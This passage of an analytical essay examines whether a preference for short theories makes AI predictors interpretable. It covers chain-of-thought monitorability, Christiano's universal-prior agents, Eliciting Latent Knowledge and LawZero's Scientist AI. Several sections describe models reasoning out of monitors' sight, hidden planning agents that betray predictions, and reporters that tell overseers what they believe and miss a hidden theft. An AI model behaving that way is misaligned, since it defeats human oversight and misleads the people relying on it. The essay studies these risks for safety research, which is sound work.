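*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. In this fit, log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, the yearly saving rose from about 0.03 to 0.23 bits per token. The network in the break-even calculation saved only 0.01 bits per token.

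OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing power, and a smaller part to help from AI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Under either explanation, the acceleration did not require making the networks' parts more readable.

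The exact size of the fall is less certain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens can raise the loss per token even when the model encodes the text in fewer bits. For example, a model that uses 1.2 bits for each four-character token uses 0.30 bits per character, while one that uses 1.4 bits for each five-character token uses only 0.28. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, a score that is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte.

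A lower loss also doesn't settle what a finished product can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's losses in response to OpenAI's. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports his comparison of losses with an index that combines many tests of ability:

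| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 compresses the text best but ranks third in ability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds the same pattern in open-weight reasoning models. Among those with equal pretraining loss, ability rose over time about half as fast as it did for the best open-weight reasoning models overall. Description length ranks the pretrained predictors, but developers can turn predictors of equal rank into quite different systems.

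### Reasoning without written steps

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read these steps even when they understand nothing about the network's internals. A supervisor or a monitoring model can check them for signs that the model being monitored is cheating or planning something it shouldn't.

Better pretraining makes the written steps less necessary. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that newer ones more often solved hard tasks without detailed steps. Training methods, network design and efforts to save computation also contributed.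 According to IT之家, Kaplan also accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning that never appears in the text.

A model that can reason silently may not always do so. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely, regardless of their later training. This is compatible with the finding that models can reason without written steps, because it concerns how much they rely on the steps they do write. According to Инк, the OpenAI researchers also warn that a model's ability to alter its written reasoning doesn't prove an intention to deceive. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. A smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain, so a developer can regain some readability by using the smaller model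 and paying for more computation.

A predictor's written steps are only evidence about the calculation that produced its answer. If selecting for shorter encodings of text also makes reasoning less visible, people can't assume that a predictor with a better score will be easier to supervise.

### Short programs that contain agents

Solomonoff's bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen. *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (Christiano, 2016) argues that their timing could matter a great deal, because some of the shortest programs that fit our observations may contain intelligent beings with their own aims.

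His argument starts with the straightforward program, which must describe the laws of physics and then specify where in the universe to find the camera whose output it should predict. In a very large universe, specifying the location could take hundreds of bits.

A rival program describes some other simple universe and runs it until intelligent life appears. It then reads its output from a place that is easy to specify, such as the first region that meets some simple condition. The inhabitants might work out that people elsewhere use Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. They could influence those decisions by controlling what is written at that place. They would copy our data faithfully to keep their program among the candidate hypotheses, and change the output when a decision mattered to them.

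It may seem that this rival must be longer, since it contains a whole civilisation. But the civilisation is a result of running the program and doesn't have to be written into it. The inhabitants can also ignore all cameras except those whose predictions guide important decisions, which leaves fewer to choose from. Suppose the lengths in bits are these:

| Part of the description | Straightforward program | Program with inhabitants |
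|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 500 | 400 |
| Where to read the output | 300 | 50 |
| Which camera to imitate | – | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 650 |

The rival then has 2^150 times as much weight, and correct predictions never reduce this advantage. When its inhabitants change the output, the predictor gives the true outcome a probability of about 2^−150. It loses about 150 bits, drops the rival and predicts well from then on. The loss is well within the 800 bits that the guarantee allows, but by then someone may already have built a dangerous machine on the predictor's advice.

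These numbers are invented, and nobody knows which total is really smaller. The inhabitants would have to discover how our predictor works and care enough to influence it. Different civilisations might also want different things, so their efforts could partly cancel out. The argument shows only that the guarantee doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

One reply is that a real predictor has too little time to simulate a universe until life evolved, and a score that penalised running time would favour fast approximations instead. This seems to rule out the version of the problem with distant civilisations, but it does not rule out a smaller version, in which a trained network contains a planning process that predicts well during training and pursues something else later. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that networks with equal loss can compute their outputs in different ways and behave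 differently on new data. However, equal loss does not indicate how common such planning would be.

Another reply is to stop when good hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a learner that imitates a person and asks that person what to do whenever its leading models give different answers. If the true program is among those models, a betrayal shows up as a disagreement before the learner acts. But to include the straightforward program in the example, the learner would have to keep hypotheses with as little as 2^−150 of the leading model's weight, and it might have to ask about an enormous number of disagreements.

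Readable hypotheses would help if an inspector could notice a simulated world inside one of them. But a language that can express every program can also express one that contains such a world. A narrower language might exclude that program, but it risks excluding the truth as well. The Scientist AI proposal, for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, responds to this risk and to the one below.

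### Asking a predictor what it knows

Even a predictor with no aims of its own can be hard to get accurate answers from. Google DeepMind researchers caution that low perplexity does not prove accuracy, PYMNTS reports in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If people often repeat a false claim, the best predictor of their writing will give it a high probability. The predictor may contain enough information to work out that the claim is false, but its score depends only on how well it predicts what people wrote.

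Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call the general difficulty *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people use the predictions to choose actions. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. A good enough predictor would represent the theft somewhere in its latent variables, since the theft affects what happens later. But the predicted video would look normal.

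People therefore train a second program, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases in which they know the answer, or think they do. Two very different reporters can do equally well on those cases. One translates the predictor's own variable for the diamond into a yes or no. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer:

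| Situation | Reporter that translates | Reporter that predicts beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond untouched | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes it in plain view | No | No |
| Thief leaves a picture in its place | No | Yes |

Only the third row distinguishes the two reporters, and it can't appear in training with the right label if nobody can tell that a theft has taken place. Their data terms are therefore equal, so minimum description length can favor one only for being shorter. The length of the translating reporter depends on how unfamiliar the predictor's variables are to us, while the length of the other depends on how hard it is to model a person, and the predictor may already contain such a model. A stronger predictor may represent the world in less familiar ways, but people would be no harder to model, so the translating reporter could become the longer of the two.

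Errors in the labels further favour the reporter that predicts people's beliefs. Suppose people label 10,000 training cases and get 1% wrong, in ways that someone who understood their mistakes could predict. The truthful reporter has to treat the errors as noise, which adds about 0.081 bits per case, or 808 bits in all. The reporter that predicts beliefs can predict the errors too, so it needs almost no extra bits to encode them. Unless the truthful reporter's translation is at least 808 bits shorter than the description of the other reporter, the score favours the one that predicts beliefs, which would miss the hidden theft.

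If the diamond's location is a natural latent, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that any predictor meeting its conditions must determine the location, so a translation exists. But this doesn't guarantee that training will select the translation over the alternative.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several ways to favour the translation. Developers could use better-informed people to label harder cases, penalise reporters that take a long time to run, or check that answers to related questions are consistent. For each method, they describe a case in which it could fail. A time penalty, for example, would help only if reading the diamond's location is quicker than predicting a person's belief, but predicting the belief could be quicker if the predictor uses unfamiliar variables. These are worst cases, and they wanted a method that would work in all of them.

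Experiments with existing models are more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly in most contexts but make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. They then fitted linear classifiers to the models' activations in contexts without Bob and applied them to contexts with Bob. The results showed that the models still represented the correct answer when they gave a wrong one. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it.

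This method needed some correct labels to begin with. Other methods use no labels and look for a direction in the activations that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation, as truth should. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) show that many other properties meet the same condition. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, such methods often found Alice's opinion instead of the truth. This is a small version of the vault problem, in which somebody's belief meets the same requirement as the truth.

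## The argument that a preference for short theories makes an AI's theories interpretable

The Scientist AI proposal would give a predictor latent variables that people can read, so that they don't have to extract its knowledge afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads this work at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal. Scientists could use a Scientist AI to find hypotheses and design experiments, and developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions when they seem too likely to cause harm.

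Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a system that favours short theories will tend to produce interpretable ones. Their argument has three premises:

1. Among theories that fit the data equally well, shorter ones get exponentially more weight.
2. Short theories break down into many simple mechanisms, each linking an effect to a few direct causes.
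3. People can state the variables in these mechanisms in words or mathematics.

If all three are true, the theories with the most weight should resemble those of human science. Bengio and colleagues claim that such theories could predict at least as well as a single large neural network and be much easier to interpret.

### From short theories to readable ones

The first premise is the usual prior, under which each extra bit halves a theory's weight. The second premise is plausible when the data have a simple causal structure. For example, twenty yes-or-no variables have 1,048,576 combinations of values, so a full table of their probabilities needs 1,048,575 numbers. If each variable depends directly on at most two others, 80 numbers are enough, plus about 150 bits to specify which variables depend on which.

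But a short description can combine things that people would keep apart. In the Automatic Statistician, compact products of kernels had fewer parameters than the expanded versions but were harder to read. In sparse autoencoders, combined features such as "blue square" could take fewer bits per object than separate features for colour and shape. The second premise also doesn't specify which variables the simple mechanisms should connect.

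The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which doesn't follow from the other two. A mechanism with only two causes could still involve quantities that nobody has a word for. Bengio and colleagues support this premise by pointing out that scientific theories explain a great deal of data and that people can understand them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because scientists can publish and teach only theories that people can understand, so any good theories that people can't understand would be missing from the sample.

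In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio gives two more reasons to expect short theories to be interpretable. First, a few discrete statements take far fewer bits than a long list of network weights. Second, a new theory can cite existing human theories, which takes few bits. Picking one entry from an encyclopedia of eight million takes 23 bits, whereas stating an unfamiliar theory might take hundreds.

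The second saving exists only if the description language already contains the encyclopedia. Including it would be sensible, because a system that considered every theory people have published could overlook only theories that people had overlooked too. But the designer would then have given human concepts short descriptions in advance. Bengio also suggests training the system to translate its theories into ordinary language and back with as little error as possible. Where a whole theory could not be translated, he would accept understandable concepts connected by numerical formulas. This training would reward readability directly, whether or not the readable theory was the shortest.

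Limited computing power may also favour familiar concepts. The equations of quantum physics are short, but nobody can use them directly to predict how a large molecule behaves. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect the AI to rely on approximate theories like those of chemistry, and on biology for larger systems. This is one of the better reasons to expect human-like variables, since people developed these sciences under a similar limit. It weakens as computing power grows, because a much faster AI could work with more detailed variables than people find practical.

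### A readable theory and an unreadable calculator

A short theory may take an enormous amount of calculation to apply. The 2025 design therefore separates the world model, which proposes and weighs theories, from the inference machine, a large neural network that answers questions by approximately averaging over those theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, whose nine rules fit on a page of code, although playing well takes a large network.

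The same difference appears in everyday questions. It is easy to say how likely grass is to be wet after rain, but saying how likely it is to have rained, given that the grass is wet, requires also considering snow, sprinklers and anything else that could have wetted it.

Only the world model has to be readable. Bengio and colleagues expect some of the network's answers to be as hard to interpret as a physicist's quick guess about how water will flow. A user could ask for increasingly detailed explanations of an answer, but the calculation inside the network would still be opaque.

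This division removes one disadvantage of readable theories. In the earlier comparison between a 1,000-bit theory and a million-bit network, the network's weights counted towards its description length. Here the network can learn from examples that the theory generates, so its weights need little information about the world beyond what the theory contains. Training the network this way takes extra computation but no extra data about the world.

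However, the network may not give the answer that the theory implies. If the theory implies a 30% chance of harm and the network outputs 1%, a person who checks only the theory will miss the error. Bengio and colleagues propose estimating the size of such errors and making the guardrail stricter to allow for them.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe a tighter connection, in which a "generator" proposes causal explanations and an "estimator" judges their probability, so that predictions have to pass through a causal model that people can inspect. The more detailed follow-up paper also allows the network to answer directly, which would be faster but would lose this safeguard.

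### Naming every variable with a statement

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make language part of the model's definition. Every variable they want to ask about is a true-or-false statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", and the statement serves as the variable's name. The central network, called the Predictor, receives a statement and some context and estimates the Bayesian posterior probability that the statement is true.

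Every statement that can be made in words, mathematics or code corresponds to a variable, so nobody could supply examples of them all. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, expects the network to generalise to unfamiliar statements, as language models already do, because those statements are made of familiar words.

Most text can't enter the data unchanged, because people lie and make mistakes, and some text, such as "Hello!", is neither true nor false. A step called contextualization turns the text into true records. A website's claim that the Earth is flat becomes a record that the website made this claim on a certain date. Bengio and colleagues call this a communication act. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven results use a different syntax, which presents them as facts. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden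 Agenda* (2026), the purpose of contextualization is to let the system learn from human text by explaining it instead of imitating it.

Someone has to decide which statements to record as facts and which as claims. Bengio would treat even claims in scientific papers as communication acts, but LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its examples of factual statements. The choice matters because the Predictor takes factual records as given. A false claim recorded as a fact could distort every conclusion that depends on it, but if it were recorded as a communication act, the Predictor would only have to explain why someone made it.

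When the system explains why A wrote X, it must include "X is true" among the possible causes. A second network, the Explainer, proposes other causes, such as A's motives or the culture A grew up in, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio uses the example of a flat Earth to explain why the system would not simply accept the majority view. No matter how many people say that the Earth is flat, a shared false belief may explain their statements better than a flat Earth would, because it also fits everything else in the data about the planet.

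The case for these named variables depends on two assumptions, which the paper numbers 4.10 and 4.11:

- **Factual latent dominance (4.10):** With enough data, the leading causal models will typically include latent variables about the world itself, and these will be central to explaining what people say.
- **Adequate natural language semantics (4.11):** With enough data and computing power, the Predictor will understand statements as intended, or at least will not confidently rule out the intended meaning without good evidence.

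The main reason given for the first assumption is compression. If compound C has property P, this one fact can explain what chemists, manufacturers and doctors in many countries write about C. Without that fact, the system would need a separate explanation for each group. Facts also constrain one another, whereas two people can easily make contradictory claims.

Compression supports the second assumption too. The same words name the fact and appear in people's claims about it, so the shortest description should give them the same meaning in both places. Bengio and colleagues call the two assumptions empirical premises and say they have not proved them.

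Short descriptions are now supposed to ensure that the variables' names have the right meanings. In 2025 their role was to produce readable variables, but this is no longer needed because every variable has a readable name by construction.

Even correct names would not guarantee that people could understand a theory. The 2026 language includes statements about individual bits of the Predictor's own outputs. Similarly, somebody could describe a whole neural network with billions of statements such as "bit 17 of the weights is 1". Each statement would be clear, but together they would explain almost nothing to a reader.

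### Ten reports about one chemical

Suppose ten people report whether a chemical is toxic, and nine say that it is. If the reports had nothing to do with one another, each yes or no would take one bit, making 10 bits in all. A shared cause shortens the message. Let T be the statement "the chemical is toxic", with equal chances of being true or false, and let each report match T 90% of the time. The probability of these ten reports is then

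½ × (0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 0.1⁹ × 0.9) ≈ 0.0194

which corresponds to about 5.7 bits. Adding T to the theory saves 4.3 bits on this one chemical.

But the calculation doesn't depend on what T means. If T were the statement "most people think the chemical is toxic", every number would be the same. A latent variable for what people say compresses the reports just as well as one for what is true. The rule requiring "X is true" to appear among the causes guarantees a variable with that name, but the variable could still follow common opinion.

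Direct measurements can separate the two. Suppose three laboratory tests, each right 99% of the time, all give the same result. The table shows the bits needed for the ten reports and three tests under three theories. The last column assumes 1,000 chemicals, with reports divided nine to one on each, and tests that agree with the majority for 900 of them:

| Theory | Tests agree with majority | Tests disagree | 1,000 chemicals |
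|---|---|---|---|
| Truth causes the reports | 5.7 | 25.6 | 7,720 |
| Opinion causes the reports and is unrelated to truth | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6,730 |
| Opinion causes the reports and matches the truth 90% of the time | 5.9 | 9.1 | 6,200 |

The third theory gives the shortest description by about 530 bits, far more than it takes to describe the link between opinion and truth. It has separate variables for opinion and truth, as Assumption 4.10 predicts. With measurements of this kind, a preference for short descriptions gives a reason to distinguish facts from beliefs.

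Many important questions have no such measurements. Suppose nine out of ten journalists say that a politician intended to mislead voters. The system might apply the 90% match that it learned from chemistry and conclude that the claim is probably true. If journalists are right about intentions only 60% of the time, this conclusion is far too confident. Correcting it would save no bits, because the reports depend only on opinion and are equally probable whatever the link between opinion and truth.

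Related facts can partly replace direct measurements. The claim that the Earth is flat conflicts with flight times, time zones and eclipses, so a system that accepted it would need many extra bits to explain them. Claims about intentions may be connected to fewer such facts. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and say that the best anyone can generally do is infer their probability.

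### Which language makes a theory short

Which theory is shortest can depend on the description language. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called the choice of language an important open question. Using natural language for the variables partly answers it, because most human concepts then have short descriptions. In a vocabulary of 50,000 equally common words, a concept with its own word takes about 16 bits, while one that needs a twelve-word definition takes about 187.

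This advantage disappears quickly if the system can define new words. A theory that uses the twelve-word concept even twice saves bits by defining a word for it. Bengio replies that a theory built on existing concepts will still be shorter than one that needs many new definitions. He is right that unfamiliar concepts start at a disadvantage, but that disadvantage is fixed, while the savings from better predictions grow with the data. If definitions totalling 10,000 bits improved predictions by 0.01 bits per observation, they would make up for their own length after a million observations.

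The same applies when no readable theory predicts well. The 2025 paper allows the world model to include a specialised neural network in a theory, but calls this a last resort because the result would not be compact. Given enough data, however, a large network can still score better than a readable theory, so a system that learned from all available text and measurements could use such networks in many subjects.

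A preference for short descriptions may also fail to determine what causes what. Two causal theories can give the same probabilities to everything people observe without intervening. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an object's mass in kilograms and in pounds. One model calculates the mass in pounds from the mass in kilograms, and another does the reverse. Both models are readable and fit the observations equally well.

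A system that never acts on the world can still learn some causes, though some critics conclude otherwise, because its data would include experiments that people have performed and because causes come before their effects. When several causal theories remain plausible, a Bayesian system averages over them instead of arbitrarily choosing one. This makes its predictions more cautious but gives a reader several explanations of the same answer.

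### Names whose meanings drift

John Wentworth's objection that calling a node "rain" doesn't make it about rain also applies to the Scientist AI. The reply is that the word "rain" appears in an enormous number of records, including forecasts, translations, measurements and contradictions, and the variable has to help explain them all. Bengio and colleagues call this semantic anchoring. If the variable's hidden meaning differed from its name, some of these records would be harder to compress.

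The size of this penalty depends on the number of records. Suppose the variable named "It rained in Montreal today" has come to mean that the streets are wet. On a dry day when cleaners have washed the streets, ten people report on the weather and nine correctly say that it did not rain. If each report is right 90% of the time, treating the statement as true makes the reports about 43 million times less probable, which adds 25 bits to the description length. On a day without any evidence about the weather, the same mistake adds nothing. The anchoring is therefore weaker when people know less about the answer, which is when they would most need the system's help.

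At the end of his 2025 talk, an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might prove hardest, and he chose this one. He said he had arguments against such drift but could not completely rule it out. He suggested tests that compare the meanings of the variables with how an ordinary language model interprets the same words. These tests would probably catch a confusion between rain and wet streets, but they would be less useful for telling truth from common opinion, because the ordinary model also learned from what people write.

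The 2026 paper replies that weak anchoring should make the Predictor uncertain, and that isolated mistakes about meaning are not dangerous because a disaster would require many mistakes that all pointed the same way. This may be enough for a guardrail, but it doesn't make the explanations reliable, since one misunderstood word can mislead a reader even if it endangers nobody.

### Beliefs that never become statements

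The network could also hold information that it never expresses in words. Bengio and colleagues try to make its answers depend on the reasons it states. The Predictor assigns a probability to each statement that the Explainer proposes, these probabilities contribute to the answer, and training penalises inconsistencies among them. A plausible explanation that did not support the answer should therefore make the system's predictions worse.

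This requires more than asking a language model to explain itself afterwards, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons are the only ones, and it has no effect when the Predictor answers directly. Language models already do more of their reasoning without written steps as pretraining improves. Bengio and colleagues accept that some internal beliefs may be impossible to put into words, and say they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

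In his talk, Bengio argued for a weaker guarantee. With enough data and computing power, people could trust the system whenever it was highly confident, although it might fail to report something it could have worked out. He extended this to uncertain events by asking about their probabilities. Whether a disaster will happen is uncertain, but "the probability of a disaster is between 90% and 95%" is definitely true or false, given the prior and the data. This guarantee suits a guardrail, which can block any action whose risk is unclear. It is less helpful for understanding a theory, because the system could leave out the most important part.

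### Ten bits of hidden aims

Readable theories would be most valuable if they exposed hidden aims. The 2025 paper argues that such aims are unlikely to appear, because longer theories get less weight. Ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would divide a theory's prior by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and elaborate aims would take many more bits. Planning to achieve the goal would also use computing power that the system needs for prediction.

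The arithmetic is correct for two theories that differ only in the added instructions. But a theory can easily make up ten bits elsewhere. A shared cause for the reports about a chemical saved 4.3 bits, so a theory with hidden aims would overtake its rival if it also included three such causes that the rival lacked. The arithmetic does not affect Christiano's argument about short programs that contain agents, because such a program may be shorter than the honest one. Bengio and colleagues cite this argument and say that it needs more research.

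Their 2026 safety argument doesn't depend on the factor of 1,024. It accepts that the posterior may include theories about malicious agents, and argues that these would appear in the system's explanations and raise its estimates of harm. The remaining danger is a trained network that differs from the posterior. The paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

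The training loss measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with about the same loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, a property they call consequence invariance.

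They illustrate R with a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve about 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they offer the figure only to give a sense of scale.

This example depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A Predictor that had learned the single false rule "gradual influence is harmless" could make all 10,000 errors. The rule takes only a few words to state, so a preference for short descriptions makes this systematic mistake far more likely than 10,000 unrelated ones. Bengio and colleagues agree that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but reply that it should conflict with other evidence and that training would not specifically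 reward it. They also say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Searches could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar loss, but a failed search would not prove that R is small.

### What LawZero has tested

The methods behind the proposal have worked only on small problems. Researchers have trained neural networks to generate causal theories roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. According to the 2025 paper, these theories were specific to one domain and short enough for a network much smaller than the largest AI models to write. A larger search would be more likely to miss good theories, because the system can't learn from a theory it never proposes. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for contextualization but doesn't give a complete algorithm.

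In November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed one experiment. Researchers disturbed a language model's activations while it read a particular sentence, by setting some of them to zero or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence it had been reading when this happened. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, often answered perfectly. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. This shows that language models can put some information about their internal state into words, which is encouraging for the Explainer. However, the experiment did not test whether short theories are interpretable, and it provides no evidence about whether a variable named "X is true" tracks whether X is true.

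Bengio and colleagues propose tests that would come closer. Researchers could ask the Predictor about the same claim both as a fact and as something people say, and check whether the answers differ where they should. They could also check that an answer stays the same when the question is paraphrased or translated, and that the Predictor doesn't accept two contradictory statements. Current networks might fail some of these tests, as Karne's results with Serbian sentences suggest.

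A Predictor that had learned well-informed opinion instead of truth could pass most of these tests, because opinions also stay the same under translation and are often consistent. A more direct test of Assumption 4.10 would withhold the laboratory results for some chemicals, including many that most people are wrong about, and compare the Predictor's answers with those results.
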